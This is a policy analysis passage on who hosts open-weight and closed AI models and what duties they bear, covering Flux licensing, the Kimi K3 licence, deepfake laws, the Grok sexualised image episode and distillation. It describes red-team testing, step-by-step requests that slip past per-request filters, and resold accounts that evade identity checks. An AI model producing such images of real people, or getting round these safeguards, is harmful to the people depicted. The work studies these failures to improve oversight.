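The team at Black Forest Labs, the maker of Flux, includes people who worked on Stable Diffusion. The company publishes its smaller models and sells the stronger ones through its API and by licence. Its website lists the current models, and Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the announcements.

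| Model | Are the weights public? | Terms for commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [klein], 4-billion-parameter version | Yes | Free under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | Yes | Free below $5 million in annual revenue; larger companies pay for a licence or use the API |
| FLUX 3.1 Image | No | API, or a licence that supplies the weights |
| FLUX 3 Max | No | Sold through the host fal |

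Prices start at $0.009 an image for the open FLUX 3 Image Klein and $0.015 for the newer, closed FLUX 3.1 Image, which came out on 3 December 2026. The higher price presumably reflects both better pictures and the lack of other sellers. The open models also serve as advertising for the closed ones, since a company can try Klein on its own computers before it buys anything.

Black Forest Labs restricted rival hosts through its licence for an earlier family of open models, FLUX [dev]. The *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025) let customers build the models into their own applications but barred them from reselling the models or offering them to others through an API. Customers had to report how many images they made and filter or review content before distributing it. The licence cost $999 a month for up to 100,000 images and one cent for each image after that, according to Black Forest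 Labs' *Overview & Pricing* (2025). These terms let the company publish weights and still collect about a cent per image from businesses that followed the terms.

Black Forest Labs also spends money on safety. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company filters sexual images out of its training data, trains its models further to suppress NCII and child sexual abuse material, and filters its hosted services. The company also sends takedown requests to businesses that misuse its models. It hired an outside company, Cinder, to attack the five FLUX.2 open-weight models before each release. Cinder ran nearly 4,000 prompts on these and competing models, including attempts to undress a person in a photograph, and people classified the resulting images.

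The five models produced prohibited images less than a tenth as often as other popular open models. The extra training had cut the failures by 77–98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. Black Forest Labs paid for the tests. It published only relative rates, so the results don't show how often an ordinary attack would succeed. The company acknowledges that the tests did not measure what happens after someone fine-tunes a model or adds an adapter. That is a large omission because many of the deepfake tools that Hawkins and colleagues counted were adapters for the first Flux models.

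Still, this is a clear case of an open-weight developer paying for work that brings in no direct income. It can afford this partly because of its investors. The company had raised more than $450 million by October 2026 and had a staff of 100, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). Large customers may also help. Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft build on its models, and such companies have good reasons to avoid a supplier known for producing sexual images of real people.

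### How far model size limits the number of hosts

A person who runs a model at home doesn't need a host. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes a model with 5.6 billion parameters that runs on consumer graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory.

The largest language models are much more expensive to host. Even if each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters took only half a byte, the weights would fill about 1,400 gigabytes. Storing them would require at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and handling customers' requests would take additional memory. At July's rental price, 18 processors would cost about $430,000 a year.

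Serving such a model cheaply takes more processors. Many large models consist of parts called experts, only a few of which process each token, and a host can save money by spreading the experts over many processors and handling many requests together. Galaxy reports that hosts use 32 to 144 processors for this. DeepSeek uses groups of 32 to process prompts and groups of 144 to generate answers. One open-source project reproduced the method with a group of 96, which would cost about $2.3 million a year to rent.

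These sums keep out hobbyists and most small criminals, but not a start-up with investors. Regulators therefore have a short list of companies to deal with, an advantage they lack with image generators. Model size does much less to protect hosts from competition. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, still has 18 sellers.

Efficient hosting software also spreads quickly. Galaxy estimates that one technique took 11 to 16 months to reach the free software that hosts share, while a later one took one or two months. A host therefore can't rely on better software to protect its margin for long, and newcomers don't have to invent the techniques themselves. They still have to find processors, and the shortage of processors may limit the number of hosts more than the difficulty of hosting does.

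### Reputation and business customers

Some buyers appear willing to pay for more than performance. Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which customers used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored better on tests. They estimated that switching would have saved customers across the market about $24.8 billion in 2025. Possible reasons for staying include brand trust, the difficulty of switching, and reluctance to use foreign models, but the study could not separate them.

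Trust may therefore be worth a lot of money to a host, but customers may base that trust on privacy and reliability. Hosts advertise zero data retention because customers ask for it. Customers may not care whether a host stops other customers from committing fraud, since few businesses gain anything when their host bans someone else.

A scandal could change this by driving away customers. Fireworks AI's customers include Uber, DoorDash and Shopify, according to Sacra, and losing a few large accounts would cost it far more than a filter would. Similar pressure made OctoML add a filter within days once its messages became public. This pressure works best on well-known hosts whose customers have reputations to protect. A small host that advertises uncensored models has few such customers to lose, and a bad reputation may even attract business.

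Investors currently give hosts another reason to keep as many customers as possible. One sceptical investor told Newcomer that venture capitalists seemed to value these companies on a multiple of revenue and ignore margins. If that is right, a host can pay for safety even while it loses money, because investors will cover the cost, but each customer it turns away lowers its valuation. Safety measures that don't reduce revenue, such as research and testing, would then be easier to justify than ones that turn customers away, such as identity checks and bans.

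### Whether closed sellers spend their margins on safety

Sellers of closed models probably earn much higher margins on computing than hosts of open models do. Alderson estimates, in what he calls napkin arithmetic, that a closed seller charging $25 per million tokens keeps about 90% of it after paying for computing. But leaked accounts put OpenAI's overall gross margin at about 60%, after expenses such as customer support and payment processing. That isn't far above the 45–50% that hosts of open models reportedly earn. The tenfold price difference in the worked example therefore exaggerates the advantage of a typical closed seller.

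The margin also has to pay for training the next model. Alderson says the leading developers spend heavily on salaries and computing to train a model, then recover the money from sales. He judged the open model GLM-5.2 a genuine competitor at 15–20% of the price. If customers agree, closed sellers will have to cut their prices or accept fewer sales, leaving them less money to divide between safety and training.

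No public figure appears to exist for how much any seller of closed models spends on preventing misuse, so the best evidence is what the companies have done. Anthropic's work on classifiers and OpenAI's attack on its own open model go well beyond what independent hosts of open models describe. But Anthropic left its biological-weapons filters off its contractors' conversations for almost a year, although it plainly had the money and software to run them.

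Higher margins let a closed seller spend more on safety but don't make it likely to, since it could keep the extra money or spend it all on training. A developer can publish weights and still pay for safety work, as Black Forest Labs does, at least while it has investors' support and sells other models that nobody else can host freely. A better comparison would divide each company's yearly spending on moderation, identity checks and abuse investigations by the number of tokens or images it sells. It would have to exclude work that mainly improves the product, such as training a model to follow instructions, because a company would pay for that even if it didn't care about misuse.

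## Licences and laws that place duties on hosts

A developer's licence or the law can require a host to pay for safety even if the host has no commercial reason to do so. A licence can let anyone download and study a model but allow only approved companies to sell access to it. This method is older than open-weight models. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) compares it to the licence changes that MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp have made since 2018, when cloud companies were selling hosted versions of their free software.

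### The Kimi K3 licence

Moonshot AI began selling Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, only through its own platform, and published the weights on 27 July. According to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, by the software developer Willison (2026), the licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, added one condition to the permissive MIT licence, requiring very successful products to display the model's name. The K3 licence, published in full with Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* on Hugging Face, sets much stricter conditions. It allows anyone, free of charge, to run, alter, fine-tune, publish and sell copies of the model, subject to five clauses.

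Clause 1 requires users to keep the copyright notice and obey applicable laws. The licence has no other rules about what people may do with the model.

Clause 2, the one that affects hosts, defines "Model as a Service" as giving a third party access to a language model, for inference or fine-tuning, with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The definition excludes finished products that use a model only within particular features, such as an application that answers questions about leases. It also excludes companies that only relay requests to models hosted by others, so the clause does not cover an aggregator such as OpenRouter if it does nothing more than that.

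A company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if two things are true:

1. The company or an affiliate runs a Model as a Service business.
2. The combined revenue of the company and its affiliates exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

Revenue from any source counts. In Huxiu's example, a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling model access needs no agreement, but a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs one before it sells its first K3 token. The definition covers access to any language model, so a company that already hosts other models meets the first condition. A company that meets both conditions needs the agreement before using K3 for "any commercial purpose". On a plain reading, Amazon would need one even to put its own copy of K3 into a shopping assistant.

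Clause 3 repeats the naming rule. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display "Kimi K3".

Clause 4 exempts two kinds of use from clauses 2 and 3. One is internal use, which doesn't make the model or its outputs available to outsiders. The other is use through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners". The licence doesn't define these partners or include a process for becoming one. Certification is valuable to hosts because their customers then need no agreement of their own. Moonshot alone decides which hosts to certify, so it could require safety checks for certification without changing the public licence.

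Clause 5 disclaims all warranties and any liability for what users do with the model or for what it produces.

Commentators disagree about how many hosts the revenue trigger covers. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and policy, calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" and suggests that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. But Huxiu reports that SiliconFlow, the largest independent seller of tokens in China, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025. A company of that size could afford to rent the processors needed to hold K3. The licence therefore gives Moonshot no contract with the smallest hosts, which are the least able to pay for a safety team.

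### What Moonshot asked for and what it got

In August 2026, Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the three companies' revenue from K3-related services. Three people familiar with the talks said they were at an early stage and that Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, had disclosed a revenue-sharing deal in July without giving the split. According to Huxiu, DigitalOcean's chief executive also confirmed a commercial agreement and said it included help with deployment and early access to the next model.

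A 30% share would take much of a host's margin. A host with a 50% gross margin keeps 50 cents of each dollar after computing costs. If it pays 30 cents to Moonshot, it keeps 20, and it would have to raise its price by about 43% to keep 50 cents again. A filter that adds 1% to computing costs would take another half a cent, so the host could still afford it, but would find it much harder to pay people to investigate abuse.

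Hosts did not compete much on price when K3 came out. Willison counted seven providers on OpenRouter, most of them charging the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A commenter in the discussion of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* blamed the licence, reasoning that hosts that need Moonshot's permission won't undercut it. This may be partly right, but hosts of the earlier Kimi K2.6 already matched Moonshot's price, and the requirement for hosts to make a deal is new, according to Interconnected.

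The talks with Amazon appear to have ended in a deal. On 12 August, according to *AWS Deployment Reference* (2026), Bedrock offered Kimi K2.5 but not yet the newest Chinese models. On 3 September, China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) still described Moonshot as in talks with all three American companies. Later that month, 吕 reported that Bedrock had added K3 and would share the revenue. It is unclear whether Google signed or whether Microsoft has a direct agreement.

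Microsoft's customers had been able to use K3 since late July without one. Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3* lists the model as running on Fireworks AI's infrastructure, calls the service a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems. TechNode explains that Microsoft's platform handles identity and billing, while Fireworks supplies the inference. Fireworks could therefore filter prompts most easily, while Microsoft is better placed to know who sent them.

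These contracts also make it easier for the US government to regulate K3 hosting. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former US official, who doubts that courts would let the government ban people from merely using downloaded weights, since a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot is clearly a transaction, so sanctions or the Commerce Department's rules on technology from foreign adversaries could more easily block it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. American officials accuse the company of copying from Anthropic's Fable, and Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. Sanctions could stop large American hosts from offering K3, though private copies would stay in use.

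### Whether any of these agreements cover safety

The K3 licence has no safety terms beyond the duty to obey the law. It does not require a host to filter prompts, identify customers, keep logs or report abuse. The private agreements might, but none of the reported details concern safety. Reuters described the revenue split, access to data and the auditing of token usage as unresolved. Moonshot would need the audits to calculate its share.

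Databricks, an American data company, hosts Moonshot's Kimi models under customer terms that give an idea of what developers ask hosts to pass on. The terms protect Moonshot's business by forbidding customers to remove Moonshot's notices or use the models to build competing products, and Databricks may suspend customers who break them. The Kimi terms contain no rule against fraud, hacking or sexual abuse, though Databricks' general customer agreement also applies and may contain such rules.

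Other Chinese developers' licences follow the same pattern. Alibaba requires hosts of its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, to get a separate licence once their revenue exceeds $50 million. It applies the same rule to "AI work assistants", which include coding tools like Alibaba's own. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B remains free under Apache 2.0, as eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports. MiniMax banned all unauthorised commercial use of its M2.7 model in April 2026. Two months later it relaxed the rule for M3, requiring permission only for products that earn more than $20 million a year.

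MiniMax's licence for its video model H3 comes closest to including a safety term. It excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, though organisations there can apply for permission if they promise suitable compliance measures. According to Huxiu, MiniMax attributed the American exclusion to a copyright dispute with Hollywood studios and the others to changing regulation, so the measures may have little to do with preventing abuse. Developers can put a real safety duty into a licence for downloadable weights, as Black Forest Labs did when it required commercial users of FLUX [dev] to filter or review images before distributing them.

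A separate agreement for K3 could include duties like these:

- The host runs a specified filter on every request, and customers cannot switch it off.
- The host verifies the identity of customers who send large volumes or ask for the filter to be relaxed.
- The host tells other certified hosts when it bans a customer for serious abuse.
- An outside auditor sends test requests from ordinary accounts and checks whether the host acts on them.
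- A host that repeatedly fails loses its certification and its early access to the next model.

The auditor would be the easiest to add, because Moonshot already wants to audit token counts. Sharing information about banned customers would be harder. American companies may refuse to send customer data to a Chinese developer, so hosts would probably need a neutral organisation to hold the records.

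Moonshot has little financial reason to ask for any of this. Its 30% share includes money from abusive customers. Strict terms could drive hosts to DeepSeek V4 Pro or Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which the MIT licence lets them host without asking anyone. A developer can demand more when its model is clearly better than the free alternatives, and K3's lead over them may not last long.

### Rules about use

Other licences try to control what people do with a model. The first licence for Stable Diffusion, CreativeML Open RAIL-M (2022), prohibited using the model to break the law, exploit or harm minors, or defame or harass other people, but it did not forbid sexual images as such. A company that hosted the model or passed it on had to include the same restrictions in its own terms, so in principle the restrictions passed from one company to the next with the model. The licence also reserved a right for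 the developer to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", though Stability AI had no technical means of reaching a copy on someone's home computer.

Stability AI later adopted a stricter acceptable use policy, which since July 2025 has prohibited using its technology to make sexually explicit content. But the 2022 licence for Stable Diffusion 1 granted permanent, irrevocable copyright permission, so people who follow its terms can argue that they may keep using the model for lawful pornography.

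Civitai has shown that a visible company pays attention to licence terms. In June 2024 it temporarily banned all models based on Stable Diffusion 3 because it considered the licence unclear, and Stability AI changed the licence within weeks. Civitai had an address, as well as a brand and income to lose, and it acted before anyone sued. But the dispute was about commercial rights. Civitai had not responded in a similar way to the 2022 licence's ban on harassment, although it was distributing thousands of models of real people at the time.

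A developer struggles to enforce a licence against users it cannot reach, as Meta found with Llama. Its acceptable use policy prohibited military uses, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not withdraw the model or close an account. It learned of the tool from published papers, and without them would probably never have known. That same month, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, so the ban on military use then mainly restricted users in other countries.

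To enforce a licence, a developer has to detect the breach, identify the person responsible and find a court that can reach them. It can do this with a large host, which advertises the models it sells and has a known address and bank, but not with an anonymous user who has a private copy. It is also uncertain whether copyright protects model weights, since a training process rather than a person sets the numbers. If a host signs a separate agreement, Moonshot can enforce it as a contract, whatever courts decide about copyright.

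### What the law requires

Legislators have targeted developers, people who make or publish abusive images, platforms that display them, and companies that supply services to abusive sites. Few of the resulting duties apply to an ordinary host that answers requests through an API.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers, and those who modify a model very heavily | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
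| EU Digital Services Act | Services that store content for users | In force since February 2024 |
| EU directive on violence against women (2024/1385) | People who make and publish intimate deepfakes | Member states have until June 2027 to apply it |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | People who create or request an intimate deepfake of an adult | Offence in force since early 2026 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish intimate images, and platforms for users' content | Offence since May 2025; platform duties since May 2026 |
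| California AB 621 | Deepfake pornography services and companies that help them operate | In force since January 2026 |
| US Commerce Department proposal on customer identity | Companies that rent out computing | Proposed in January 2024; binding only if the department makes it final |

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It exempts developers of open-source models from part of the documentation, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

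K3 may not count as open-source under these rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it requires separate commercial licences for particular uses or restricts use above a certain scale, and clause 2 appears to do both. By charging hosts, Moonshot may therefore have taken on documentation duties that it would have avoided with an MIT licence, unless K3 is a systemic-risk model, in which case those duties apply under either licence.

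The guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the developer of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Training an adapter takes far less. Hosts that run a model unchanged generally do not become its developer either. However, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and a second company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the second company takes on the developer's duties. This exception could matter for H3.

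The Digital Services Act applies more directly to distribution platforms. A service that stores files for users must let people report illegal content and must act on the reports, or it may become liable for the content. The Act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store. Hugging Face's practice of deleting items after others report them resembles the minimum the Act requires. It is hard to say whether an adapter counts as illegal content under the Act, because a file that can produce illegal images of a person is not itself an image.

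Lawmakers have started to address the tools themselves. In early 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both backed adding nudify systems to the AI Act's banned practices. In December 2025 the UK government announced plans to outlaw creating and supplying nudification tools. The effect on hosts depends on how a ban is worded. A ban on tools designed to undress people would cover a website that advertises the service but could miss a general image editor that undresses people when asked. A ban that also covered systems without reasonable safeguards would reach most of the image editors that AI Forensics audited.

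The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the platforms' duty, which applies mainly to services that exist to share users' content. Civitai's public gallery fits that description, but a host that returns a picture privately to the customer who asked for it probably doesn't. The duty covers images, so a victim could have a picture removed while the adapter that produced it stays online.

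California's AB 621 comes closest to placing a duty on companies that supply services to nudify sites. It lets victims and public prosecutors sue those who knowingly help to create or spread sexual deepfakes. If a company supplies a service that keeps a deepfake pornography site running, and continues for more than 30 days after receiving notice and evidence, the law presumes that it broke the rules knowingly. This can apply to cloud companies and payment processors. It could also apply to a company in OctoML's position if its customer's main business were sexual deepfakes, but it might not have applied to OctoML itself, because its customer Civitai was a general image platform.

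The notice requirement spares suppliers from investigating every customer, but someone else then has to identify the suppliers. A prosecutor can demand the payment records needed for that, but few victims could get them on their own.

The Commerce Department's proposal would have made such tracing easier by requiring American cloud companies, and foreign companies that resell their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. But the proposal covers services on which customers can run software of their choice, so it would include a host that rents processors by the hour but probably not one that only sells answers from K3. The rule could identify the operator of a nudify site that rents its own machines, but not a criminal who uses a hosted language model.

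### Objections

Privacy is the most serious objection to identity checks and compulsory logs. Lawyers, journalists, abuse victims and political dissidents have good reasons to use a model without giving their names. Thieves have already stolen prompts from several hosts, and prompts linked to passports would be worth more to them. A law could reduce the danger by requiring identity checks only for high volumes or for models without refusals, and by letting hosts filter requests without storing them. Such filters can run even on encrypted inference services, but they miss some attacks spread over many requests.

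Small hosts object to the expense of these duties. A rule that required every host to employ a safety team would favour Amazon and Microsoft, and might leave fewer places to run models that the largest companies choose not to sell. Exempting small hosts, as the K3 licence does with its revenue trigger, protects competition but makes it easy for abusers to find hosts without these duties. A better rule would require every host to take inexpensive measures, such as running a free classifier and closing accounts after a valid complaint, and would require audits and investigators only from companies with more revenue.

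Some hosts will operate from countries that do not enforce such rules. The AI Act formally applies to foreign companies that supply models in the EU, but regulators can do little to a company with no staff, assets or bank account in the EU. How much this weakens the law depends on the hardware the model needs. An image generator that fits on a home graphics card can run anywhere, but a host of K3 needs many expensive processors and a company willing to rent or sell them, which gives governments some influence even over hosts they can't prosecute. California's law puts similar pressure on deepfake sites, since a foreign site may still depend on an American cloud company or payment card network.

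## When withheld weights do not prevent misuse

A company that holds the only copy of a model is easier to regulate, but it may leave its controls off. People it turns away may also use someone else's account or download an equally good model.

### Grok's image editor

On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X began letting users alter photographs of real people by asking the chatbot Grok, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Musk's AI company xAI owns X and makes Grok. It withheld the weights of Aurora, the image generator behind the feature, so it could have used every control that OpenAI had over DALL-E 2 in 2022. Users asked Grok in public replies to put women and children in bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok posted the results in the same conversation.

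Use of Grok to make images rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X from that day to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used one AI model to identify images of women and another to judge which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

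Others made their own counts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports figures from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). Bouchaud sampled images for AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed*. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed one day of Grok's output for Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

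| Count | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | A random 20,000 from 29 December–8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million in 11 days |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December–1 January | 53% contained people in minimal attire |
| Oh | 24 hours of posts in early January | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or nudifying |

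CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and applied their share of the sample to Grok's total output of about 4.6 million images. It did the same with 101 sexualised images of children to get its estimate of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few images of children, chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

The definitions matter more than the sampling. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, and none of the four counts could establish whether the person had agreed. Some of the pictures were presumably of the users themselves, as Musk's was. The counts also differ. Spread over nine days, 1.8 million images is about 8,300 an hour, more than Oh found on the day she studied, even though her count was not limited to women. Still, every method gives thousands of images an hour.

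Oh's total was almost 100 times the combined output of five other such sites, according to heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok*. Open image models and nudify services had been available for three years by then, but a service with private weights made this kind of abuse far more common because it was free, needed no skill and was built into a network where the photographs were already posted.

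### What xAI changed

X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, ten days after launch. On 14 January it announced that nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok made about 200,000 sexualised images of women each day before the first limit, based on the average rate in the New York Times estimate.

xAI didn't have to invent a control. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to make nude images but complied with requests for revealing clothes. The company already had a working safeguard and had drawn the line in a place that let the abuse through. It also had a commercial reason to be slow. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images.

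Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations before X widened its limits. According to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), Malaysia blocked Grok, and some countries lifted their bans after the company added safety measures. The European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act. Legislators also began working on the nudify-tool bans described in the previous section.

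A central operator, even a reluctant one, can restrict a model for all its users at once. xAI did so for Grok's X account within about two weeks, whereas no government could have obtained a similar change to the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's computers. But Conger and colleagues found that the limits did not cover Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. On X, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

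Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured how often Grok still generated sexualised images of real people. From 19 February to 27 March, they used ten accounts to collect about 2 million recent public conversations with Grok, and selected the 51,477 in which it had generated an image. They used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, to classify whether the user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and whether Grok had complied. The model flagged 2,643 conversations. After human annotation, the researchers estimated that about 1,500 conversations, or 3% of those with generated images, actually contained such an image.

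The 65% and 3% figures are not directly comparable, because CCDH counted any sexualised picture, while Fontana and colleagues counted only those that a user had requested of a real person. They also could not load the images from 1,436 conversations, some of which X may have removed for breaking its rules. The 3% does show that abuse continued for at least two months after the company said it had stopped it. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets.

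Many of the requests changed a picture step by step. In 60.4% of the abusive conversations the user asked for more revealing clothes, and in 14.7% the user asked to change the material or transparency. A filter that checks each request alone may find nothing wrong, so Fontana and colleagues recommend safeguards that consider the whole conversation. xAI could build such a safeguard because it holds the whole conversation on its servers.

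X was also slow to remove what Grok had made. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on the site, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and images from deleted posts could still be opened at their direct addresses. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes accounts that disappeared after people reported them for making sexual deepfakes with Grok, then came back. In an earlier experiment that Fontana and colleagues cite, researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X, which removed none of them within three weeks. When the researchers complained about copyright instead, X took the images down quickly, so it evidently could remove images and did so when the law gave it a stronger reason.

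### Access that somebody else resells

Even a seller that applies its controls can lose track of who is using the model. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

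An attacker does not need a model's weights if they can get its answers. Someone with an account can charge to pass on other people's requests, and the developer then sees only the reseller. The marketplace that Dragos found worked in roughly this way, and some of its sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. Unlike Amazon, which is authorised to resell Claude, such a reseller has no contract that obliges it to check anybody.

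Filters can still work when access is resold, because each request reaches the developer's server. A filter that blocks a request from a known customer will also block it from an unknown one. Resale weakens identity checks, rate limits and bans much more. The developer may have verified the reseller's identity but not the buyers', and if it closes the reseller's account, the buyers can move to another reseller. Logs also become less useful, because one account may mix a criminal's requests with those of a hundred people who only wanted a lower price.

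The illicit market for accounts makes it risky to relax filters for trusted customers. Anthropic would like to let verified security testers do work that it blocks for everyone else. An account with those permissions would sell for more than an ordinary one, and its buyer would get past both the identity check and the filter.

In its statement, the NCSC did not say how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access, so we can't tell whether stricter checks by closed sellers would have prevented many of the attacks or just sent the attackers to open models.

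### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation also works through the front door. A company sends prompts x₁, x₂, … to a strong model, saves the answers y₁, y₂, …, and trains its own model to give similar ones. In the simplest version it adjusts its own weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the new model gives to the strong model's answer. The strong model's weights appear nowhere in the formula. A seller can cap the number of requests, look for accounts that behave like data collectors and forbid the practice in its terms, but it can't sell answers without giving customers something to learn from. Resellers make the caps easier to evade by spreading the requests over many accounts.

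On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

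The case for withholding weights depends partly on how much of open models' progress comes from distillation. If most of it does, selling access to a closed model helps create an open competitor that lacks the original's filters. If little of it does, the open models would have been developed anyway.

A test from July 2026 is weak evidence that copying has limits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tried Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes as measuring how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The benchmark uses 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. The headline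 of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the difference, possibly because a company can copy only the answers it gets, and American models refuse a lot of this work. If so, their filters would offer some protection against copying as well as against direct misuse.

K3's safeguards did not block the development or use of attacks, so whatever skill Moonshot had given the model was available to anyone who asked.

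### How far open models trail

The marginal risk that a developer avoids by withholding a model, meaning the harm its release would have added, can be written as a simple sum. Suppose that misuse of a model causes harm at a rate of h₁ a month if anyone can download it and h₀ if only its developer sells it, and that an equally capable open model appears after T months. Withholding then prevents

(h₁ − h₀) × T

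If an equivalent model is already freely available, T is zero and withholding prevents nothing, however dangerous the model is. Withholding also prevents nothing if the seller applies so few controls that h₀ is as large as h₁. The case of Grok suggests that h₀ can even exceed h₁ when the closed service is much easier to use than the open alternatives.

The best estimates of T are for cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) looked for the earlier closed model that each open model matched. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website. It also tested the models in simulated company networks. One of these requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

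AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI, a research group, found a gap of six to seven months using its own index of cyber tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026, found that the gap had broadly held.

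| Open model | Test | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI's new simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 months to its launch, 5 to its open weights |

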